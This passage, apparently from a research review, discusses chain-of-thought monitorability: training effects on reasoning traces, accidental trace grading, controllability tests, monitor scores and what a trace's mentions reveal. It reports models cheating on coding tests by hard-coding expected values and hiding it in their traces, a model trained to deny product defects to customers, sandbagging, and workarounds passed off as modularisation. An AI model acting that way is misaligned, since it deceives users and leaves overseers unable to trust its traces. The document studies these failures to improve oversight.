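Long proofs in research mathematics have many steps that depend on earlier ones. The content of a trace mattered most for problems like this in the iGSM experiment, and dots should help least with them. The OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem therefore very probably needed a relevant trace. Kambhampati doesn't dispute the achievement ("We are in wondrous times"), but thinks that models can do well in mathematics and code without learning a general method of reasoning, because programs can check their solutions and so provide a clear training signal. The proof can't settle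 whether the model learned such a method, because mathematicians can verify it without knowing how the model found it, and outsiders have only the rewritten summary of the trace.

Someone with access to a frontier model's raw traces could test directly whether their meaning matters by taking long problems that the model can't solve without a trace, replacing parts of the trace with equally fluent text from another problem, and measuring how accuracy changes with the number of dependent steps. Making the replacements natural enough would be difficult. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), which concludes that the content of a trace matters and its length doesn't, describes a pilot with 335 wordier versions of traces. The model being tested rejected the first token of every one, even when an identical model had written them under a different prompt.

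## How training shapes the wording of a trace

Developers can deliberately give a model a style of reasoning by training it on example traces or by rewarding the wording of its traces. They can also do it unintentionally by rewarding good answers, because this changes the same network that writes the trace. A phrase like "for readability" could come from any of these three kinds of training.

### Readable examples and a language reward

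In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek describes using both deliberate methods. It had first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model for correct answers and for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. R1-Zero became good at maths and coding, but its traces were hard to read and often switched between languages.

For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of readable traces. Some came from R1-Zero, and human annotators cleaned them up. DeepSeek trained a model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy plus a reward equal to the share of the trace's words that were in the target language. The language reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer traces they can read.

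A longer version of the paper, published in *Nature* later that year, explains the style of the examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often because users found that style more engaging. DeepSeek adds that the vivid style comes mostly from its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much.

R1's traces sound like a person thinking partly because users liked it. That doesn't make them unfaithful, but a trace entirely in English earned the full language reward even if it left out the cue that decided the answer. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open-weight models, calls it a "happy accident" that models mostly reason in ways people can understand, but R1's developer worked to make this happen.

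### Rewards for what the trace says

A developer could go further and reward or penalise a trace for its content. For example, the developer might penalise every trace in which the model writes that it will hard-code the values a test expects. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly, or by hard-coding the values without writing about it.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns of the second outcome, but notes that earlier experiments gave mixed results. In some, models learned to obscure their reasoning, while in others the traces stayed legible despite pressure from the reward. One likely factor is how much the model needs the words that the reward discourages. A model can say nearly anything in one language that it could say in two, which may be why R1's language reward lowered its performance so little. But if a model has to write down a plan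 to carry it out, penalizing the plan leaves it with fewer ways to get a high score.

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), OpenAI repeats its commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. A trace is more likely to contain evidence of any bad behaviour if nothing in training favours traces that look good.

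In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks for something more like faithfulness. Claude's reasoning may be exploratory, but it should be continuous with the final response and reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. Continuity is much easier to check than whether the reasoning is the true one. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, some traces contained arguments for the right answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one, which at least alerted the reader to a problem. Training that only made traces more continuous with their answers could remove that warning without making the traces more faithful.

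### Accidental grading

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some traces. During part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the language models that scored attempts could also read the traces. OpenAI found this after building a system that scans training runs for such grading.

OpenAI concluded that mistakenly giving graders access to the traces probably had little effect. The access made no easily measurable difference to the scores the graders gave, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the monitorability score. In separate experiments, grading traces didn't change the properties the researchers measured. All but one of those experiments exposed more samples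 to grading than the training of any released model had.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group that read an early draft of the disclosure, mostly agrees with OpenAI in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked down only those, it would have marked down 1.5 attempts in every 100,000 (0.015 × 0.001). The model might have learned not to mention such goals, and the monitorability score wouldn't have changed. Redwood points out that the training run may have been so large that even this fraction of it exceeds the amount of training in most published research on the subject.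 It puts the chance that the grading suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

If this happened, the model would have learned which reasons not to give. Models already seem to avoid giving some reasons, since they reported a respectable reason for leaving Einstein off a list far more often than a hateful one.

Anthropic made a similar mistake when training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research argues that other influences may matter more than small amounts of accidental grading. For instance, OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model may inherit flaws in the older model's traces. A commenter on Redwood's review adds that training on example traces might teach a model that its trace should look nice, even if the model that wrote the examples was easy to monitor.

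### Rewards for the answer

Training can change the style of a trace even when graders never see it. If graders prefer confident, well-organised answers, training adjusts the network to produce them, and its traces may change in the same way, an effect researchers call spillover. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training that supervised only the output led a model to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks it hadn't seen. In the docstring example, a model whose graders reward documented code may also write more about documentation in its traces.

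Rewards for answers are also bad at removing phrases that do nothing. Suppose that at a certain point in a trace, a model writes "for readability" with probability p. Let R₁ be its average reward after writing the phrase and R₀ its average reward after leaving it out. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the average push on the phrase is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

A positive push makes the phrase more common, and a negative one makes it rarer. If the phrase doesn't affect the answer and the reward depends only on the answer, then R₁ = R₀ and the push is zero. Training then tends to leave the phrase about as common as it was, whether the model learned it from human text or from example traces.

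A phrase can also stop being useful. Early in training, the phrase "remember that the temperature can be negative" may help a model write correct code, so it becomes common. Later the model may learn to handle negative temperatures without the reminder. R₁ − R₀ then falls to zero, but nothing makes the phrase rarer. Some researchers call such phrases vestigial reasoning, after body parts that have lost their function.

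Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it estimates rewards from a limited number of attempts. If the successful attempts happen to contain a useless phrase, the update makes that phrase more probable along with everything else in those traces. The network also uses the same parameters for many tasks, so a phrase that helps with one kind of problem may turn up in others where it doesn't help. These effects could explain some of the decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found, and why they were mixed in with steps that mattered.

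A length penalty would discourage phrases that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. But it also trains the trace directly, and it can remove text that readers need. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces and had an AI model grade them for legibility and coverage, as Emmons and colleagues had done. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

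### Whether rewarding answers makes traces easier to monitor

Training on answers alone can make traces more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. During training, they ran hint tests in which another model, the monitor, read the traces and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitor's score is the share of influenced answers it identifies multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears.

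| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain in steps 300 to 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds of data | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early in training, though the early figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best score within the first 300 steps and may include some luck. The gains depended heavily on the training data. After training on science, Qwen3-4B's traces became slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code. Better performance on a task did not reliably go with traces that were easier to monitor.

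Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to responses becoming less varied and to the models paying more attention to the prompt. Attention from the answer to the trace was often lower when monitorability was higher. Attention is only rough evidence of what a model uses, but this suggests that a trace can become easier to monitor without having more influence on the answer. That could happen if a model adopted a narrower style that regularly mentioned hints.

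### Changing the style on request

Researchers can also study a trace's style by asking the model to change it. Trace controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the wording of its trace. OpenAI released CoT-Control, a test with over 13,000 tasks, to measure this. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

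In March 2026, the 13 reasoning models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI also used software to search for prompts that raised the scores, and the prompts it found worked on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new ones.

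Longer traces may fail more often partly because they contain more chances to slip. If each sentence independently has a 98% chance of complying and a single slip counts as failure, a 50-sentence trace will pass 36% of the time and a 200-sentence trace less than 2% of the time.

In September, OpenAI reported a much higher score for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, on three sets of questions:

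| Model | Traces that follow the instruction |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Scores rose on all three sets and for all eight types of instruction. If these traces had about 50 sentences each, and one slip counted as failure, the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% would correspond to an increase from 92% to 99% in the share of sentences that complied. The underlying skill may therefore have changed less abruptly than the scores.

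One example in the card does show a clear difference in what the models attempted. The user asked a physics question and told the models to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters in their traces. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to comply, and did not alternate the letters. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote almost nothing but a formula, which gave 54.2. Astra wrote out a derivation in alternating letters, with a slightly more exact calculation that gave 54.13. All three chose the right answer, so Astra followed the style instruction without losing the content of its reasoning.

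### What makes a trace easier to control

OpenAI was still looking for the cause of Astra's high score when it published the card. The score had risen especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. In the March study, by contrast, reinforcement learning on maths cut a small OLMo model's score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not graded Astra's traces to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture weren't responsible. It found that controllability rose along with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing a trace.

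*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a broader study that OpenAI researchers published in November, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. Models could do more without a trace if their base model was better at predicting text, and some architectural changes had the same effect. The researchers treat controllability and the ability to work without a trace as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

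The kind of training data may help explain why reinforcement learning has opposite effects in different models. A controllability test measures how well a model follows instructions, and training on maths problems gives it little practice at that. Xiong and colleagues found that instruction-following data produced the largest early gains in monitorability. If such data also makes traces easier to control, the same training run could make a model better at both revealing hints and restyling its trace. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by measuring monitorability and controllability in the same versions of a model.

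### Adaptation and habit

If a model has low controllability, it probably isn't tailoring its trace to a reader. A model that can't write its trace in lowercase when a user explicitly asks is less likely to be choosing a reason like "for readability" based on what it infers the reader would like. This evidence isn't conclusive, because giving a customary reason may be much easier than following an unusual rule about letter case.

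When a model's trace has low controllability, it keeps its usual form even if a user asks for a different one. That suggests a strong habit, which may include giving customary reasons, so low controllability is no evidence against a style learned in training. OpenAI may well be right that low controllability is good news for detecting deliberate concealment, but it doesn't show whether "for readability" is the real reason a model added a docstring.

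Low controllability is no longer an argument against adaptation in a model like Astra. But following an instruction about a trace is different from changing the trace unprompted, and OpenAI also looked at what Astra writes when nobody has asked it to change its style. In a test called Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal code modularisation (dividing a program into separate parts, which programmers generally consider good practice), while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. The "for readability" problem is more serious here, because the customary reason makes cheating look like tidy coding.

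OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment. A model that had learned to justify its code with customary reasons might write the same thing. Researchers could test whether the model is adapting to a reader much as with the docstring, by varying whether it expects anyone to read its trace and counting how often such reasons appear. If they are only a habit, they should appear about as often either way.

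### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Developers who don't want to grade traces for style or content could reward them for being informative. Anwar and colleagues do this by giving a trace a higher reward the more it helps to predict the model's own output. For a prompt x, they sample several traces, each with its output. The reward for a trace z with output o is

r = (1 / length of o) × [ log P(o | x, z) − log( average of P(o | x, z′) over all the sampled traces z′ ) ]

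Suppose a programmer asks the model for the temperature converter twice. One trace contains a plan for a formula, the other a plan for a lookup table, and the model writes each program as planned. If the formula program has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5. Without the division by length, the reward for its trace is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If both traces contained only "I'll write clean, readable code", the formula program would be equally probable after either, and the reward would be log(1), or zero.

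The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It gives no extra reward for making already informative traces more informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, because the model could otherwise gain reward by giving its words a private meaning.

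Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair models with damaged traces. One was a small Qwen model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on coding tests and hide this in its traces. As a control, they also trained it to write longer traces without rewarding informative ones.

| | Before | Informative traces rewarded | Longer traces rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
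| Programs that pass hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that a monitor detects from the trace | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but there was much less of it. To find out why cheating had fallen, the researchers swapped traces between the old and new models. Most of the improvement came from the new model writing traces that the old one would also have turned into correct code. In this case, the content of the trace had a large effect on the program.

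The second model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that would deny product defects to customers. After the new training, its rate of denial fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that a monitor could detect from the trace rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. For the model trained to write shorter traces, the method restored 56% of the lost score on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

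It also helped models with undamaged traces. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor that read partial traces became 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the response would be safe. The traces were shorter than before, so extra length can't explain the improvement. Removing text that the model had copied from its output into the trace hardly changed the results, so copying explains little of it either.

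Some evidence suggests that the traces also became more faithful. Before training, the Qwen model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that contained only the answers to the tests. Afterwards, its trace more often described the method that the program used. On the harmful requests, however, the researchers measured no increase in the trace's influence on the response. In a test of ethical judgements, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a biasing cue. These differences are well within the margins of error, and the traces had roughly doubled in length.

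This training doesn't necessarily correct false reasons, because a trace can correctly predict what a model will do but give the wrong reason for it. "I'll add a docstring for readability" and "I'll add a docstring because I usually do" get the same reward if the same code is equally probable after both. To favour the true reason, developers would also need something like the paired prompts that Pres and colleagues propose.

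## What a reader may infer from a trace

Many of the experiments so far invite a sceptical argument about reasoning traces:

1. Models learn to write traces from text that people wrote for readers.
2. Text of that kind gives customary reasons.
3. Customary reasons can differ from the causes that actually operate.
4. So a trace is no evidence of the process behind an answer.

This argument from expected style works fairly well for a phrase like "for readability". But its premises don't support extending the conclusion to every sentence in every trace.

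The first premise describes how training begins, but reinforcement learning then favours whatever leads to high-scoring answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace at this stage to the network's activations, because training shapes both mainly through what they contribute to the answer. A sentence may therefore be in a trace because it helps produce the answer, whether or not it fits the expected style.

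The second premise has some exceptions. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in a task often write openly that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Programmers don't write this way when explaining their code to a reader, though villains in fiction may talk like this.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows that the third premise is true, but the premise is only that the reasons a model gives *can* differ from the causes of its answer. The same model did calculate the square root of 0.64 when it wrote that it was doing so.

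Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A sentence is evidence of a cause if the model is more likely to write it when that cause is operating than when it isn't. A learned custom can meet this condition. For example, a model might pick up from programmers both the phrase "for readability" and the habit of using it mainly when someone will read the code. The premises don't establish how often a model writes the phrase in each situation, so we can't infer from them whether the phrase is evidence.

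### Needing to write and tending to write

The argument is weakest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, give two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the network can fit between its bottom and top layers, the model has to write down some intermediate results. The second is propensity, a tendency to write reasoning down even when the model could manage without it.

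Propensity is less dependable, because further training could weaken the habit, and a model might suppress it if it learns that someone reads its traces. Necessity comes from the design of the transformer, but it guarantees only that the text contains some information the model uses. The model could in principle write in a private code, though Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words in their ordinary sense by default. A trace could also contain the innocent part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. Korbak and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

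Most hint tests measure propensity, since a model can copy a letter from the prompt without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It first repeated one of Anthropic's experiments with simple hints on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It then collected 199 difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options. When METR gave Claude multiple-choice questions twice without any hint, Claude corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. For each model, METR kept only the maths problems that model had failed in all ten attempts.

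They also wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. One was a fake record of a code change that gave the expected answer as the length of "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet consectetur adipiscing elit" plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. A model that answers 4,056 to a problem it otherwise can't solve has almost certainly used the clue.

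To find out which clues required a trace, METR had each model solve the clues alone and answer immediately. If a model got at most 1% of a clue's variations right, it needed a trace to use that clue. METR collected 21,272 runs with such clues from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue, and it may have misjudged those three.

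This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR illustrates it with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and an imaginary trace that attributes the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to 16 to get 23. The trace counts as faithful because it contains the whole calculation, even though the story about the dream is false. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. So the models wrote out the calculation because they needed to, but they didn't reliably report where the numbers came from.

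METR suggests thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as the model's account of itself. On this view, a reader can learn the most from a trace when the model needs it to do the thing the reader wants to know about.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly classified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It still detected about 99% when the clues were so simple that traces often didn't acknowledge them, presumably because a trace looks suspicious when it gives the right answer to a hard problem without ever solving it.

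These detection rates may be too high. The runs without a clue used problems that the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may partly have been distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that the effect of necessity holds generally across the eleven models it tested. For simple hints, its AI judge required the trace to refer to the planted answer or rely on it, but for complex hints the trace only had to perform the calculation. Like METR's relaxed definition, the standard for complex hints allows a trace to pass without giving any reason for the calculation.

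The models that Bürger and colleagues tested left the patient's sex out of the trace even when they needed a trace to reach the diagnosis. They probably didn't need written steps to take sex into account, whereas the models in METR's study needed them to use the clue. METR expects that simple influences, such as a bias against some applicants when a model reviews résumés, may leave no sign in the trace, but that complicated plans should be easy to detect.

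Fewer tasks now require a trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which Astra succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

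### How much a monitor can learn

OpenAI measures what another model, the monitor, can work out from a trace, without requiring the trace to be a complete account. Its suite of 13 evaluations, published in December 2025, has three types of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect from the trace that this changed the model's behaviour.
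- **Process tests** use tasks with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** look at something researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the trace or the model's actions.

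The process tests depend on the experts' lists being complete. For 36 + 59, an expert would probably have listed carrying the 1 and left out the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used.

The suite's score, called g-mean², is in its simplest form the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, which is the score Xiong and colleagues used. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores 0 because it clears none of the honest ones.

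Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. About 40 of the 60 hinted answers are then due to the hint, by the same reasoning that Bürger and colleagues applied to patient sex. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, it is scored as catching 75% of those 40, on the assumption that all 30 flags are among them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this is an upper bound. Twenty of the flags could be on answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor has caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%.

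The score also becomes meaningless when a hint has no effect, since there is nothing for the monitor to detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how this misled OpenAI. During one training run, the model largely stopped sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Its monitorability score on a sandbagging test then fell because the monitor lost points for failing to find sandbagging in ordinary mistakes. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples to select questions on which the hint has a clear effect, and calculates the score from the other 40%.

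OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and outputs. But they did very badly on one test of sycophancy, where a model may change its judgement to please the user.

Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint, also improved monitoring, though mainly when the monitor could read the new trace the model wrote before replying.

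A longer trace isn't necessarily more informative than a shorter one. OpenAI compared models at different settings for how much to reason. In Anthropic's hint tests, traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

A trace can get a high monitorability score without being faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but any monitor that knows the fact can follow it. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, and considers faithfulness alone too strict a requirement and difficult or impossible to measure. That makes sense for catching misbehaviour. But a programmer may want to know why the docstring is there, and a monitor could predict docstrings perfectly without explaining that.

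### Judging which steps matter

A reader who can follow a trace may still not know which sentences made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September, define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the chance of the model's final answer:

importance = P(final answer | trace including the step) − P(final answer | trace before the step)

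The researchers estimated the chance of a final answer at each point in a trace by having the model continue from there 50 times. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which left the chance of its final answer unchanged. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and propose a check, so a reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

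Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in Qwen3-1.7B's answers to maths problems were consequential with its thinking mode off, and the share was lower with it on.

The readers in this study were language models. Even the best, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored only one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models to find the consequential steps, and looked at the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps ranked highest by the stronger of these models were consequential, close to the best possible score. In traces that ended in a correct answer, the figure was only 8% to 16%. The difference may arise partly because the consequential step in a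 wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The text of a correct solution seems to contain much less evidence of which steps are consequential.

The experiments used small models and mostly maths problems, and a stronger judge might do better. The measure can also give a necessary step a score of zero, which affects how to interpret the 1.8%. Suppose a model finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 always writes the first remainder, 147. Because every continuation would have included 147, writing it doesn't change the chance of the final answer. Its importance is therefore zero, even though the next division needs it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic. A low score means that the step was predictable, but the model may still have needed it.

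Du and colleagues' conclusion that thinking mode ensures more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins" seems too strong. They base it on the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step, which rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on. But each continuation in their measurement includes all the reasoning still to come, so a model that reliably works out the answer in writing would give the same result.

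### What a mention and a silence are worth

How much a reader should learn from a sentence depends on how often the model writes it when it is true and when it isn't. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a certain cue, such as a professor's opinion in the prompt, influenced an answer. Assume that the model mentions the cue as a reason in 25% of traces when it had an influence and in 1% when it didn't. In 1,000 such answers, the cue influenced 200, and 50 of those traces mention it. It didn't influence the other 800, and 8 of those mention it anyway. So if a trace mentions the cue, the probability of influence is

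50 / (50 + 8) ≈ 86%

Of the 942 traces that don't mention an influence, 150 come with influenced answers, so the probability that such an answer was influenced is about 16%. The lack of a mention hardly changes your estimate, though a mention would change it greatly.

The table repeats the calculation for two other cases, starting from 20% each time.

| Assumed model | Mentions the cue when it had an influence | Mentions it when it didn't | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
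| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seldom mentions cues | 25% | 1% | 86% | 16% |
| Usually mentions cues | 90% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Forced to report cues | 90% | 68% | 25% | 7% |

If a model usually mentions the cues that influence it, a trace that doesn't mention a cue is also informative. A mention rate near 90% is plausible. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer and found words referring to the hint in about 88% of the traces. But that study counted any reference to the hint, while the calculation counts only traces that give the cue as a reason.

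The last row is loosely based on the 68% rate of apparent false reports that Mehta found after instructing models to report hints. That rate may be too high, but if it were right, a mention would raise the probability only from 20% to 25%. The model in this row mentions real influences as often as the model in the row above, but so many of its other traces also contain mentions that a reader can learn little from one.

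*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found a similar trade-off in one experiment. The monitor detected a nudge's influence on the model more often when the nudge was explicit than when it was implicit, but it also raised more false alarms. The g-mean² scores were nearly equal, at 0.486 and 0.496.

How strongly a mention suggests influence depends heavily on the rate of false mentions. If the model in the first row mentioned cues falsely 5% of the time instead of 1%, a mention would raise the probability of influence to only 56%. The starting estimate also matters. If only 2% of answers were influenced, a mention would raise the probability to just 34%, even with a 1% rate of false mentions. That is still a 17-fold increase, easily enough to justify a closer look.

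A cue's absence from many traces can be stronger evidence against its influence than its absence from one. If the first model answered the same question ten times, and the cue influenced either every answer or none, ten traces that didn't mention the cue would lower the probability that it had influenced them from 20% to under 2%. This assumes that the omissions are independent. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled repeatedly, the chance of a mention barely rose for some kinds of hint, so a model may consistently leave out the same thing, in which case the tenth trace without a mention would add almost no evidence.

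The same arithmetic shows when the argument from expected style succeeds. If a model writes "for readability" in 60% of its traces when the prospect of a reader caused it to add the docstring, and in 60% when something else did, the phrase shouldn't change your estimate of the cause. If the rates were 60% and 10%, the phrase would be good evidence that the prospect of a reader was the cause, however customary the phrase is.

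### Four sentences from a coding trace

Suppose the programmer asks for the temperature converter again, this time with some tests, and the trace contains these sentences:

- "I'll add a docstring for readability."
- "212 − 32 is 180, and 180 × 5/9 is 100, so the test should expect 100."
- "Wait, a lookup table can't handle 98.6, so I'll use the formula."
- "The last test still fails, so I'll just return the value it expects."

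The sentence about the docstring makes it likely that the function will have one. It is weak evidence of why, because models can give the usual reason whether or not it applies. To find out, the programmer can count docstrings with and without a reader, as described earlier.

The calculation is better evidence of the process. Once the model has written 180, every later pass can use it, and if the model couldn't have found 100 without writing anything, it must have used the text in some way. But here it could easily have recalled that water boils at 212°F and 100°C, without needing the calculation. To check, a researcher can change the intermediate value and see whether the result changes to match. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) did this on two tasks and found that the final answer often changed as expected. The altered number should be one the model might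 plausibly have written, since Kang and colleagues found that a model can shift its attention away from a number that looks wrong. An unusual temperature, such as 317.3°F, would also make a better test, because the model is unlikely to have memorised its Celsius value. If the result still doesn't change, the model may have recalculated it, so a changed result is more informative than an unchanged one.

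From the change of plan, a reader can predict that the code will contain a formula. A half-written lookup table in the trace would be good evidence that the text did change course. The word "wait" alone is weak evidence, since models also write it when their answer is already settled. To measure how much the sentence announcing the change mattered, a researcher could use Du and colleagues' method. The researcher would have the model continue 50 times from just before the sentence and 50 times from just after it, and count the programs that use a formula in each set. If the share rose from 30% to 95%, the sentence marked a real decision. If it was 95% both times, the model was already very likely to use the formula. Neither result would show that 98.6 was the reason for the change. To test that, the programmer could specify that the function will only receive whole numbers and see whether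 the model keeps the lookup table.

The admission about the failing test deserves the most trust. A model imitating good programmers would have little reason to write it, so false admissions are probably rare, and the calculation above shows how much that strengthens a mention as evidence. The model might still write the admission and then fix the bug properly. Reading the code and running it on temperatures that the tests don't include would show whether it did.

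A trace with no such admission shouldn't reassure the programmer. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence that the model is safe. Returning a fixed value takes very little reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra often described its workarounds as ordinary modularisation. The programmer should run the extra temperatures whatever the trace contains.
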